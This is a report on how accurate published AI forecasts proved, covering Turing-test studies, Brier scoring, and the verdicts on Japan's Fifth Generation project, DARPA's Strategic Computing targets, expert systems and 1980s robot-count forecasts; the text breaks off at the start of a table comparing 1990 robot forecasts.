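# How accurate were published AI predictions from the 1980s to the 2010s?

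## How a past forecast can be scored

Since the 1980s, governments, companies and academic groups have published many dated forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), such as when computers would understand speech, when cars would drive themselves, how many jobs machines would take over, and when a machine would match human workers at everything. Most of those dates had passed by December 2026, so those predictions can now be compared with what happened. Researchers have scored some sets of forecasts and published their methods and numbers, but many others have not been scored. Scoring either kind requires rules, because even a forecast full of numbers can be hard to judge.

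The British mathematician Alan Turing made the field's most famous prediction in 1950, well before the 1980s, and few forecasts are as specific. He described an "imitation game", now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes of questions.

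*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online version of the test with one witness per game and a five-minute limit. Interrogators took GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, for a human in 49.7 per cent of 855 games when it ran on its best set of instructions, and in 6 per cent of games on its worst. They took ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for a human 22 per cent of the time, and real people only 66 per cent of the time. On its best instructions, GPT-4 easily passed a bar of 30 per cent, the figure that Turing's 70 per cent implies, and was level with a bar of 50 per cent, but it failed to pass for human as often as humans did. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) traces the popular 30 per cent bar to Turing's sentence and argues that 50 per cent is better, since at that rate interrogators do no better than chance.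 Turing offered his figure as a prediction and never called it a pass mark.

The result also depends on who the judges are. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had interrogators question two witnesses at once, which is closer to Turing's own game. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, over the real human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36 per cent of the time without that persona. Without a persona, Meta's Llama 3.1 fooled 26 per cent of psychology undergraduates and 47 per cent of paid online participants, so it missed Turing's threshold with one group and passed it with the other. ELIZA nearly reached the threshold, at 27 per cent with the online group. Turing's prediction can fairly be scored as true but up to 23 years late, though that verdict depends on decisions about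 the threshold, format and judges that Turing left open.

### Horizon, due date and baseline

A forecast's due date is the year by which the forecaster expected the event to happen, and its horizon is the number of years from the forecast to that date. Turing's forecast had a due date of 2000 and a horizon of fifty years. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) classifies horizons of one to five years as short, six to ten as medium, and eleven to thirty as long.

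An error of five years is small for a forecast made fifty years ahead but large for one made three years ahead. Some scoring studies therefore count a forecast as right if the event happens within 30 per cent of its horizon on either side of the predicted date. Under that rule, Turing's forecast would have counted as right if it had come true as late as 2015. But the rule doesn't show the size or direction of the error, so the verdicts below state the error in years.

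A baseline is a simple rule that a forecaster ought to beat, such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues". *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. It passed the rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat him. A forecaster who picked 1997 by intuition would have been just as accurate, but would not have beaten the baseline.

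### Scoring a probability

For forecasts with probabilities there is a better tool than "right" or "wrong". Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score for weather forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to write down anything except what they believed. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

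B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and xᵢ is its outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event a 30 per cent chance and it happens, the gap is 0.7 and the score is 0.49. If it does not happen, the score is 0.09. Someone who knows nothing about the event and says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way, so the forecaster does worse than that person if the event happens.

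A single event is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Brier's example has ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best to say 30 per cent every time, which scores 0.49 on the three occasions with rain and 0.09 on the other seven, an average of 0.21. The forecasts in the example did better, averaging 0.095. (The 1950 paper gives double these figures, 0.42 and 0.19, because Brier added the scores for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2.) Always forecasting the past frequency is another baseline, and it is usually harder to beat than always saying 50 per cent.

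Squaring the error removes the reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes an event has a 30 per cent chance and states a probability f expects to score 0.3(1 − f)² + 0.7f², where lower is better. The expected score is 0.30 for a forecast of zero, 0.25 for 50 per cent, and lowest, at 0.21, for 30 per cent. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them "is fooling nobody but himself".

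Forecasters are well calibrated if things to which they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Brier checked this on 85 real forecasts and found the forecasters overconfident, because it rained only about half the time when they put the chance of rain at 80 per cent or more. Good calibration is not enough on its own. Someone who gives heads a 50 per cent chance on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone predict a toss.

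Probabilistic forecasts also need a judge to decide what has happened. Levermore (2023) scored a 2016 survey in which AI researchers had estimated when machines would be able to do 32 tasks. Levermore judged that machines could do 10 of the tasks by February 2023, but put the range of defensible answers at 7 to 15. Each of these judgments affects the survey's Brier score.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

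Few of the older reports on AI contain probabilities, and they have other defects too. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the history of AI forecasts in 2016 and later looked for lessons in long-range forecasts of every kind, meaning those with a horizon of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that there was little to learn from them.

The most common obstacle is vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether that would include a machine that can only pass IQ tests, or a program that beats people at chess. Other forecasts are precise, but the data to check them are missing. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers whom Muehlhauser commissioned to check this found figures for other years but not for 2000, and had to guess at the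 trend in between.

Scoring a forecast also depends on how confident the forecaster was. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a good record if they were 50 per cent sure of each and a very poor one if they were 90 per cent sure. Most long-range forecasters never gave a number, and words like "likely" do not help because people use them for very different probabilities. A high hit rate may also just reflect easy questions, such as Muehlhauser's example of predicting that world population will be above 5 billion in ten years' time. The lack of a baseline for comparison is therefore a serious problem.

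Muehlhauser also found that forecasters usually had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for probabilities on precisely worded political questions, some with horizons of up to 25 years. In 2019 most of the longest forecasts had not yet come due, but *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) has since scored judgements from 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. So we can learn from long-range forecasts if the people who set them up plan for scoring. Most AI reports from the 1980s to the 2010s were not designed this way, and later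 readers cannot correct the forecasters' incentives or recover the confidence they left unstated. Readers can still look up a trend line and decline to judge forecasts that are too vague.

### Six verdicts

The sections below give Brier scores and calibration for sets of forecasts that came with probabilities. Every other claim gets one of six verdicts, as of December 2026.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
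|---|---|---|
| Met by its date | The thing happened by the due date | A chess program passes Kasparov's level in 1997 |
| Met late | It happened after the due date; the verdict gives the delay | Turing's imitation game, due in 2000: up to 23 years late |
| Happened sooner than claimed | It came clearly before the year the forecaster named as the likely one | AI writes good Python code: researchers in 2016 gave even odds by 2026, and Levermore ruled it done by early 2023 |
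| Partly met | One part of the claim came true and another did not | Turing's forecast again, if the computer's size is part of the claim |
| Not met | The due date has passed and the thing has still not happened | A robot in every South Korean home by 2020 |
| Too vague to judge | Reasonable readings lead to different answers | "High-IQ machines" by 2000 |

A forecast that something will happen "by 2020" counts as met by its date even if the thing happened in 2012, because 2020 was a deadline. "Sooner than claimed" applies when the forecaster named a likely year or said that something would not happen before a given year. For illustration, the Python entry treats the researchers' even-odds date as a single claimed year, but the survey reported probabilities, so a Brier score is the proper measure of the forecast.

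Turing appears twice because he also expected the computer to need a storage capacity of only about 10⁹, and GPT-4 is several orders of magnitude larger. The checker has to decide whether the size is part of the claim or an aside, and here it looks like an aside. Kott and Perconti let their assessors give partial credit of roughly a quarter, a half or three quarters in mixed cases. A single label, "partly met", is cruder, but it doesn't imply that anyone can measure the difference between 0.75 and 0.80 of a prediction.

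The South Korean case is harder to score because reports disagree about the date and about whether the government was stating a goal or a prediction. In July 2006 UPI's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) reported that the Ministry of Information and Communication wanted a robot in every home by 2020, after a trial of machines that would clean, care for pets, read to children and identify visitors. A passage quoted by Econlib (2006) gives the year as 2013, while the South China Morning Post's *I, robot* quotes a reader of a technology website who put it between 2015 and 2020. Reuters, however, reported that the government predicted a domestic robot for each family by 2020. A ministry may set a target it doubts it will reach, so a missed target is weaker evidence of bad judgement than a missed prediction.

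No one defined "robot" either. On the loosest reading, any robot vacuum cleaner would count. LG Electronics' *LG 로보킹, 국내 누적 판매량 업계 첫 40만대* (2016) put the company's domestic sales at 400,000 since 2003, some 300,000 of them since 2011, when LG had about half the market. That suggests all makers sold around 600,000 machines over those five years. The country had some 20 million households, and only four years remained until 2020. The forecast fails even on this reading, and Muehlhauser allows a vague claim to be scored when every reasonable reading gives the same answer.

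Many careful forecasters write that something "could" arrive "if research goes well", and a verdict of "not met" is unfair to them because it ignores those qualifications. Kott and Perconti also lost such qualifications when they rewrote hedged statements as definite ones, and they acknowledged that they had to ignore one author's long discussions of uncertainty.

### Six kinds of claim

A single hit rate for all AI forecasts would mix very different things, so each claim also belongs to one of six groups. These include hardware and cost trends, such as forecasts that the number of transistors on a chip will keep growing at a steady rate. Information tasks cover language, speech, games and reasoning, including chess and the imitation game, while physical tasks cover driving and handling objects. Forecasts about adoption and market size include a robot in every home and the Japanese Robot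 Association's forecast, which Econlib quoted, that personal robots would be a business of more than $50 billion a year by 2025. Forecasts about jobs are a separate group.

The remaining group of forecasts is about when human-level AI will arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that nobody has a measure of progress towards that goal comparable to a chess rating. Such a forecast is therefore hard to check until it comes true or its due date passes.

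Forecasts need to be sorted with care, because one sentence can claim both that a technology will exist and that people will adopt it. A robot vacuum cleaner on sale in 2003 is enough to confirm that a machine would be able to clean a floor, but it is only weak evidence that every household would own one. Kott and Perconti deliberately separated the two kinds of claim. They counted a technology as available if a prototype had passed its tests, someone was selling it, or anyone in the world was using it, even experimentally. They argue that readiness is easier to judge than adoption, which also depends on markets and, for weapons, on whether a war breaks out.

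### The sample, and what forecasters left out

This report includes a forecast if a government, company or academic group published it with a date, the text is still available, and at least some of its claims are specific enough to check. Where researchers have already scored a set of forecasts, the report attributes those scores to them, notes that they chose the sources, and keeps the scores separate from its own verdicts. Individual forecasters such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil are covered through these existing scores.

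The sample is not random. Reports survive and stay easy to find partly because they were famous, and some became famous by being strikingly right or wrong. The rule also leaves out forecasts that companies kept private and reports too vague to check. The percentages therefore describe only these documents, not all AI forecasts of the same kind. A stated rule still guards against a habit Muehlhauser complains of, in which people who think long-range forecasting works list the prescient cases and people who think it is hopeless list the failures.

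Judging every claim in a forecast still misses omissions, which are important developments the forecast did not mention at all. A 2005 report on household robots could be right in every claim and contain no hint that people would soon be holding long conversations with software. Most scoring studies ignore omissions because they cover only the statements in the text. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study and of the literature in general. They consider failing to foresee a technology as serious as falsely predicting one, since a country that fails to foresee a decisive weapon may first encounter it in an enemy's hands.

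A forecast's omissions can't be scored as a percentage, because nobody can list everything the forecaster might have mentioned. Hindsight also makes omissions look more obvious than they were. The sections below therefore describe the large omissions next to the verdicts but leave them out of the counts.

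## Two government programmes of the 1980s and their targets

In the early 1980s Japan and the United States each published a roughly ten-year plan to build computers that would reason and understand ordinary language. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 and ran it from 1982 to 1992 at a cost of about 54 billion yen. In the United States the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research at universities and companies, ran Strategic Computing from 1983 to 1993 at a cost of about $1 billion.

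### When a target is also a forecast

Officials who ask for money to meet a target by a stated date are doing more than announcing a goal. They are forecasting that the target can be met by then if the money is provided. The American example is DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, a plan issued in October 1983, which states that "we believe that the goals are achievable".

The funding condition roughly held. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years, and *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history with the same title as the plan, puts the total at just over $1 billion over eleven years. But budget cuts hit the programme in the mid-1980s, and a new office director who thought AI was not ready reduced spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. The cuts may therefore partly explain a missed target for 1992, but a missed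 target for 1986 is the forecasters' error.

The plan also had to persuade Congress to fund the programme. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and conceived the programme, wanted to develop general abilities and see what uses emerged. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, judged that Congress would not pay for that and insisted on three military machines with target dates: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for naval commanders.

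Someone making a pitch tends to name the year by which success could come if little goes wrong, whereas a neutral forecaster might name the year by which it is as likely as not. Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle project, told Roland and Shiman that he asked computer vision researchers what they could deliver and when, and then "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected strenuously and settled for a compromise that they still considered too hard. Kelly wanted demanding milestones because he thought they would drive the research forward. The published numbers were therefore more optimistic than the experts' own, so a missed milestone is weaker evidence about the experts' judgement than it seems.

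Pitches also tend to combine many advances in one machine. The naval system needed a speech recogniser, a program that understood English, several expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules from human specialists to one narrow task) and a much faster computer. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being ready on time, there would be only a 24 per cent chance that all four were. The chances were not really independent, since a faster computer would help with everything else, but the forecast for a whole system can still be unreasonable when the forecast for each part is reasonable.

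### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented its plan for a fifth generation of computers at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The first four generations were based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips, respectively. Users of the fifth would talk to the machine in everyday language, and it would answer by reasoning over large stores of knowledge.

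The planners chose logic programming as the foundation. In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z", and the computer works out what follows. Applying a rule once counts as one logical inference. The target was a machine that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second, when computers of the time could make perhaps 10,000 to 100,000. The planners intended to reach this speed by having many processors apply rules at the same time.

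By the project's final conference in June 1992, its Tokyo institute had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and written an operating system and a programming language for them. On simple test programs the machines passed 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range. The institute also showed programs that reasoned about legal cases and proved theorems, but none of them could hold an everyday conversation. Computer makers did not adopt the hardware, because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap.

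The project achieved only part of what it announced in 1981. Its engineers built the inference machine they had described, roughly on time. They did not produce the conversational computer that had made the project famous, and the project had narrowed its work to parallel inference well before the end. Roland and Shiman credit the project with a significant contribution to Japan's computing infrastructure, but find that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade.

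Some members of Congress saw Strategic Computing as the answer to Japan, so the Japanese government's alarming forecast helped the US government's forecasters to raise money.

### What DARPA put in writing

DARPA attached fiscal years, which end on 30 September, to a series of steps in speech, vision and language. For speech these were:

- 1986: 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise
- 1988: sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, with the system adapting to each speaker, in low noise
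- 1989: connected speech from any speaker with a 200-word vocabulary, in severe noise and under high stress
- 1992: sentences from any speaker with a 10,000-word vocabulary and natural grammar, in moderate noise

The system for noisy conditions was meant for a fighter cockpit, and the 10,000-word system for a command centre. The Good Science Project's account for research programme managers gives the vocabulary target for the cockpit as 500 words, but the dated list in the plan gives 200.

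DARPA's language targets were simple typed commands in 1986, understanding paragraph-length reports on one subject in 1988, and "substantive understanding of streams of textual information" in 1993. DARPA gave no test for whether understanding was "substantive".

DARPA described the vehicle most vividly, asking readers to imagine a machine that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 km/h, plan its own route from a digital map, avoid obstacles and report what it found. The text gives no year for the whole vehicle, but sets 1992 for its vision system, which had to be able to carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment.

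DARPA estimated the computing power required by scaling up from laboratory experiments. One experimental robot of the time stopped after every metre of corridor and computed for 15 minutes before moving again. To do the same at a walking pace, it would have needed a computer about a thousand times faster. For the outdoor vehicle, the planners estimated 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. The plan's section on vision put the long-range requirement at a trillion operations a second, 10 to 100 times higher, which suggests how little anyone knew about the computing power vision would need.

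### Speech and language

The best results came in speech recognition. Roland and Shiman report that in 1987 Carnegie Mellon University had a system that recognised 1,000 words from any speaker with 95 per cent accuracy. DARPA had not asked for that vocabulary until 1988, and had allowed the system to adapt to each speaker. The system was slow, however. Roland and Shiman say it ran at ten times real time (ten seconds of computing for every second of speech), though the Good Science Project describes its speed as real-time. By 1987 Texas Instruments also had a 200-word system in F-16 fighters for pilots to try. Neither Roland and Shiman nor the Good Science Project says whether it worked for any pilot without training, as the 1989 target required.

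Roland and Shiman write that 10,000-word systems for any speaker were running by the end of the programme in 1993, which would mean the 1992 target was met at most a year late. But DARPA never stated how accurate the system had to be, so one that got many words wrong would still qualify, and Roland and Shiman give no error rate. The Good Science Project agrees that the speech work kept to its original goal, but it draws heavily on Roland and Shiman's book, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also lists the vocabulary of about 4,500 words in IRUS, a system that the company BBN built for the Navy, as an achievement in speech recognition. Roland and Shiman class IRUS as a program for understanding queries in English rather than turning sound into words.

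The method behind these systems was statistical. Speech researchers described English with 48 basic sounds plus silence, and used hidden Markov models to estimate from recordings how probable a given stretch of sound would be if the speaker were uttering a given series of them. A second set of statistics recorded which words tend to follow one another. If A is the recorded sound and W a possible sequence of words, the recogniser looks for the W that makes

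P(A | W) × P(W)

as large as possible. The first term cannot separate "turn right" from "turn write", because they sound the same. The second can, because "write" hardly ever follows "turn".

Large-vocabulary speech recognition reached the public some years later. In 1997 Dragon Systems began selling a program that took continuous dictation on an ordinary personal computer, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. Users first had to read aloud to it for a while. Neural networks cut error rates sharply from about 2010, and by 2016 Microsoft's researchers had matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations. So a system that could loosely satisfy DARPA's wording existed by about 1993, but it took some twenty years more to build one that most people would say understood anyone's speech.

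Roland and Shiman judge that the programme exceeded its milestones in language. One of its systems, PROTEUS, processed Navy reports of broken air compressors in 1986, two years before DARPA's target date for a system that could understand texts on a single subject. But a program that can process reports about compressors cannot necessarily process texts on other subjects, and it is unclear whether the 1993 target required that ability.

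### The vehicle

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a box-shaped, eight-wheeled robot with a video camera, and DARPA set a series of public demonstrations for it near Denver. In May 1985 it followed a road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. Its vision system steered for 870 metres, and it used dead reckoning for the rest. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country on a route it chose from a map, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks. That November it averaged 14 km/h on a road, reached 20 km/h, and steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h.

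The vehicle passed its early demonstrations, but Roland and Shiman describe many problems with its vision system. Dirt that lorries had tracked onto the road caused errors, as did shadows, patches of fresh asphalt and low autumn sun on polished pebbles. The University of Maryland's first road-following program sometimes modelled the road as folding back under itself. Its replacement assumed that the ground was flat. The next one handled hills but not curves, and the one that handled both ran too slowly on the onboard computers. The engineers had hoped for one general method but found that each new condition needed another special one. They also tuned the software to the test track because a demonstration was always approaching. One obstacle-avoidance program that worked on roads failed in a car park.

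DARPA dropped the milestones after the November 1987 demonstration and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, having spent over $13 million on its first phase. The Army, its intended customer, had never asked for it, and an officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white. The vehicle had reached a third of the speed set in the 1983 plan, on a road, four years before the vision system was due. The work might have gone further with more time, but DARPA's 1987 planning had already given up the 1992 goal of reconnaissance in a changing environment.

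The same programme paid Carnegie Mellon for a cheaper vehicle, a converted van called NavLab, with no schedule of public demonstrations. In 1988 a graduate student there, Dean Pomerleau, published a different way to steer it, using a small neural network called ALVINN that learned from about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. The Good Science Project quotes the project's manager, Chuck Thorpe, as saying that Pomerleau was ready to drive it on the Pennsylvania Turnpike in 1990. In 1995 a later NavLab, with a system that combined learning with an explicit model of the road, steered itself for 98 per cent of a trip from Washington to San Diego. Roland and Shiman note that one of the later NavLabs ran from a laptop developed without the programme's help, and no laptop of the 1990s came close to 10 billion instructions a second. Steering along a motorway is much easier than crossing a battlefield,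 but the planners had overestimated the computing needed for roads because they assumed a way of seeing that required a lot of computation.

### The pilot's assistant and the admiral's planner

DARPA described the Pilot's Associate as a set of expert systems that would watch the aircraft, track threats, revise the mission plan and take spoken orders. In a March 1988 simulation, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised on evasive action. It took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, which was no slower than the developers had expected at that stage. When they later tried to make it work under realistic conditions, it could not reliably recognise the manoeuvres of other aircraft or predict where they would lead, and its expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. The system never reached a standard cockpit, and its Air Force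 managers wrote in 1991 that the programme "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design".

The naval planner did better. DARPA's 1983 description said it would guess the enemy's intentions, simulate possible responses and write the operation plan. The Navy set up a test room at its Pacific headquarters in Pearl Harbor, with the same live data as the real command centre, where officers tried each version. By 1987 the system had cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes. Roland and Shiman count two of the five expert systems planned for the headquarters as ending up in useful service. They also report, without testing it, a claim that DART, a later logistics planner, helped enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI.

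### Computing speed

DARPA planned a signal-processing computer that could perform a billion operations a second by 1986 and a trillion by the end of the decade. The Connection Machine, which ran up to 65,536 simple processors at once, was sustaining 2 to 10 billion calculations a second by 1988. In late 1996, ASCI Red, which Intel built for the US Department of Energy from thousands of ordinary microprocessors, became the first computer to pass a trillion on a standard test.

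The planners had a trend to work from here, whereas no comparable one existed for machine vision. In 1983 they knew that single processors were getting faster by 20 to 30 per cent a year at most, and concluded that larger gains would have to come from running many processors in parallel.

### The verdicts

These verdicts are this report's own. The delay runs to the year when some system could do what the claim describes, whoever built it.

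| Claim | Due | State at the programme's end | Verdict | When and how the ability arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: at least 100 million inferences a second | 1992 | Passed on simple tests | Met by its date | 1992, parallel logic machines |
| Japan: conversation in everyday language | 1992 | Narrow demonstrations only | Met late, about 30 years | 2022–23, language models trained on very large amounts of text |
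| DARPA: 1,000-word speech, adapting to the speaker | 1988 | Working in 1987 for any speaker, but slow | Met by its date | 1987, statistical models |
| DARPA: 200 words from any speaker in cockpit noise | 1989 | 200-word system on trial in F-16s | Partly met | 1987 for the vocabulary; independence from the speaker unclear |
| DARPA: 10,000 words from any speaker | 1992 | Running, accuracy unstated | Met late, by at most a year | About 1993 in laboratories, statistical models; reliable for most people in the 2010s, neural networks |
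| DARPA: understanding reports on one subject | 1988 | Done for equipment failures | Met by its date | 1986, programs built for a single subject |
| DARPA: "substantive understanding" of text | 1993 | Narrow subjects only | Too vague to judge | On any subject, 2022–23, language models |
| DARPA: vehicle crosses 50 km of open country | About 1992 | Cancelled in 1988 after short drives | Met late, about 13 years | 2005, machine learning |
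| DARPA: Pilot's Associate | End of programme | Simulator version only | Partly met | No single year, since the claim bundles many functions |
| DARPA: naval battle management | End of programme | Two expert systems in service | Partly met | 1986–87 for some planning tasks, hand-written rules |
| DARPA: a billion operations a second | 1986 | Passed by 1988 | Met late, by at most two years | By 1988, massively parallel computer |
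| DARPA: a trillion operations a second | 1990 | Not reached | Met late, about six years | 1996, thousands of microprocessors |

Several of these labels could change on a different reading. The 2005 date for the vehicle refers to a DARPA race in which five driverless cars finished a course of more than 130 miles along desert trails, which are easier than open country. But the course was much longer than 50 kilometres, so a date somewhat before 2005 is possible.

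The claims that came true on time, or nearly so, were numerical targets for a single ability. The complete military systems did worse. Roland and Shiman blame the gaps between the parts and conclude that the programme "failed for want of connection". Expert systems show the same pattern. DARPA wanted general-purpose software that developers could adapt to any subject. Two companies tried to build it, but working applications came to depend on software written for a single subject.

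### Was the aim right and the route wrong?

Computers now hold conversations, transcribe speech and drive cars, so the planners may have been right about what computers would eventually do and wrong only about the method. They relied on hand-written rules, whereas later engineers let machines learn from examples. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) come close to this view in *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They concede that the land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate "did not succeed", but present them as early steps towards driverless cars and Apple's assistant Siri. All three had worked on DARPA's programmes, which may make their account generous.

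The vehicle's history fits this reading well. The hand-built road-following programs failed whenever conditions changed. Within a few years, programs that used machine learning did better, and the team that won the 2005 race credited its win to its emphasis on machine learning.

Speech recognition does not fit the explanation that the planners chose the wrong method. The programme's speech researchers were already estimating probabilities from recordings in the 1980s, and that approach produced the results the targets called for and then the first commercial dictation programs. Neural networks later replaced the hidden Markov models, but they too learn from recorded speech. The planners were wrong only about how long the work would take. The naval planning system does not fit the explanation either, because hand-written rules were good enough for it.

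Japan's inference machines are the clearest counterexample. The engineers followed their announced route and reached the promised speed, but there was little demand for the result. The target was met on time but was a poor forecast of what would matter, because the systems that eventually conversed in everyday language did not use logic programming or hardware of that kind.

More generally, a sensible aim does not make a forecast accurate. A computer that talks was a sensible goal in 1950 and in 1981, and it would have remained one however long it took to achieve. But the planners also set a date and used it to justify their request for money. A thirty-year delay on a ten-year forecast is a large error, whatever the merits of the goal.

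Almost nobody checked at the time whether the goals had been met. By the late 1980s DARPA had redirected the work towards high-performance computing, and Congress never demanded an account of what had become of the original goals. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before the book was finished, and never gave the authors complete access to its files. That makes a whitewash unlikely, but some of the test results relevant to these verdicts may still be in files the authors never saw.

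The 1983 plan has two large omissions. It lists machine learning among the functions to improve but gives it no dated steps like those for speech, vision and language. It also treats computer networks as a tool for the programme's own researchers, although Kahn had helped to design the protocols on which the internet runs. Barry Leiner, a DARPA manager, chose to keep networking research out of the programme. By the time networking joined in the late 1980s, the National Science Foundation had taken over the lead in government support for networks.

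## What the 1980s expected of expert systems and factory robots

While the Japanese and American governments were funding work on machines that would reason in ten years' time, companies were buying technology that already worked, including expert systems for office and engineering decisions and robots for welding and painting. Muehlhauser (2016) finds that the AI enthusiasm of the early 1980s was about commercially useful expert systems rather than human-level AI. Most forecasts from this period therefore concern sales, factories and jobs, which are easier to check than claims about intelligence.

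### A program that configured computers

The best-known expert system was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers chose their computers' parts from a long list, and their orders often had missing or incompatible parts. R1 turned each order into a specification for a complete, workable computer.

R1 stored the order as a set of facts and, separately, a set of rules in the form "if this, then that". One rule might add a controller if the order included a disk drive but no controller for it. R1 searched for a rule whose conditions all matched the facts, carried out its action, updated the facts and searched again. Adding the controller could trigger a rule that assigned it a slot, and a shortage of slots could trigger a rule that added a cabinet. The program finished when it had placed every part.

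These rules were all the information R1 had about computers. If DEC introduced a new disk drive, R1 could not look it up in a manual or infer from its purpose that it needed a controller. Someone had to write new rules and make sure they did not interfere with the old ones. A technician can recognize an unfamiliar part and ask for help, but a rule-based program may apply a rule that no longer fits and give a wrong answer with no sign of error.

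DEC's problem suited this method because the list of parts was finite, its technicians could state most of the rules, and anyone could check the result. By 1986 R1 was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, according to the textbook by Russell and Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes. According to the same passage, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, which saved an estimated $10 million a year in total. That is a quarter of what R1 saved alone, and an average of about $100,000 per system. Expert systems did save companies money, but anyone who took R1 as typical would have expected far too much.

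### An AI market that was hard to measure

By the late 1980s nearly every large American corporation had its own AI group. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). On the panel, Roger Schank of Yale described meeting a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park solely for expert-system companies. The developer believed these programs already contained everything a human specialist knew.

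Dollar forecasts of the AI market are difficult to score because analysts disagreed about what to count, and forecasts for factory automation have the same problem. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little valued the factory automation market at over $24 billion for 1982, a year that had already ended, but nearly half of that was "computing technology" and only $0.26 billion was robots. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, noted in *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* that published estimates varied enormously and that Little's categories probably included equipment that was not programmable at all. If two firms can differ several-fold about the previous year's sales, a forecast for 1990 can be right under one firm's definition and wrong under another's.

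Much AI software of the 1980s was written in Lisp, and several companies sold expensive workstations, called Lisp machines, designed to run it quickly. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough for much less money. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics, the best-known maker, followed in 1993. Japan's inference machines lost out to general-purpose computers in the same way. Grosz recalls in *Whither AI* (2005) that the boom was over by 1993–95 and that various expectations from the mid-1980s had not been met.

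### How many robots by 1990?

Forecasts about robots are easier to score because people counted robots. At the end of 1982 American factories had about 7,000, and the car industry was the main user. Magazines were announcing a robot revolution, and the state of Michigan wanted to know how it would affect jobs there. *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983) answered that question for Michigan and then for the whole country.

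Hunt and Hunt first collected other people's forecasts of the number of robots in 1990. Joseph Engelberger, president of Unimation, the leading US robot maker, forecast growth that implied 150,000, as did a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds in the hope of reaching a consensus. The securities analysts Laura Conigliaro and Paul Aron forecast about 122,000 and 95,000 respectively, and the industry's trade association expected 75,000 to 100,000. Hunt and Hunt settled on 50,000 to 100,000 and wrote that they were confident the range would contain the true figure.

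The number of robots did not reach Hunt and Hunt's forecast. Associated Press' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991) gives the trade association's count as 37,000. Hunt and Hunt's starting figure for 1981 came from the same association, so a change of definition is unlikely to explain the gap.

OTA had used the firm Tech Tran's projection of 69,200 for the 1990 total. According to a note in *Programmable Automation Technologies*, the technical chapter of OTA's study, the analyst Eli Lustgarten thought the projection might be 30 to 50 per cent too high, while the trade association thought it might be too low. Cutting the projection by 30 to 50 per cent gives 35,000 to 48,000, although a strict reading of Lustgarten's words gives a slightly higher range.

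| Forecast | US robots in 1990 | Compared with 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
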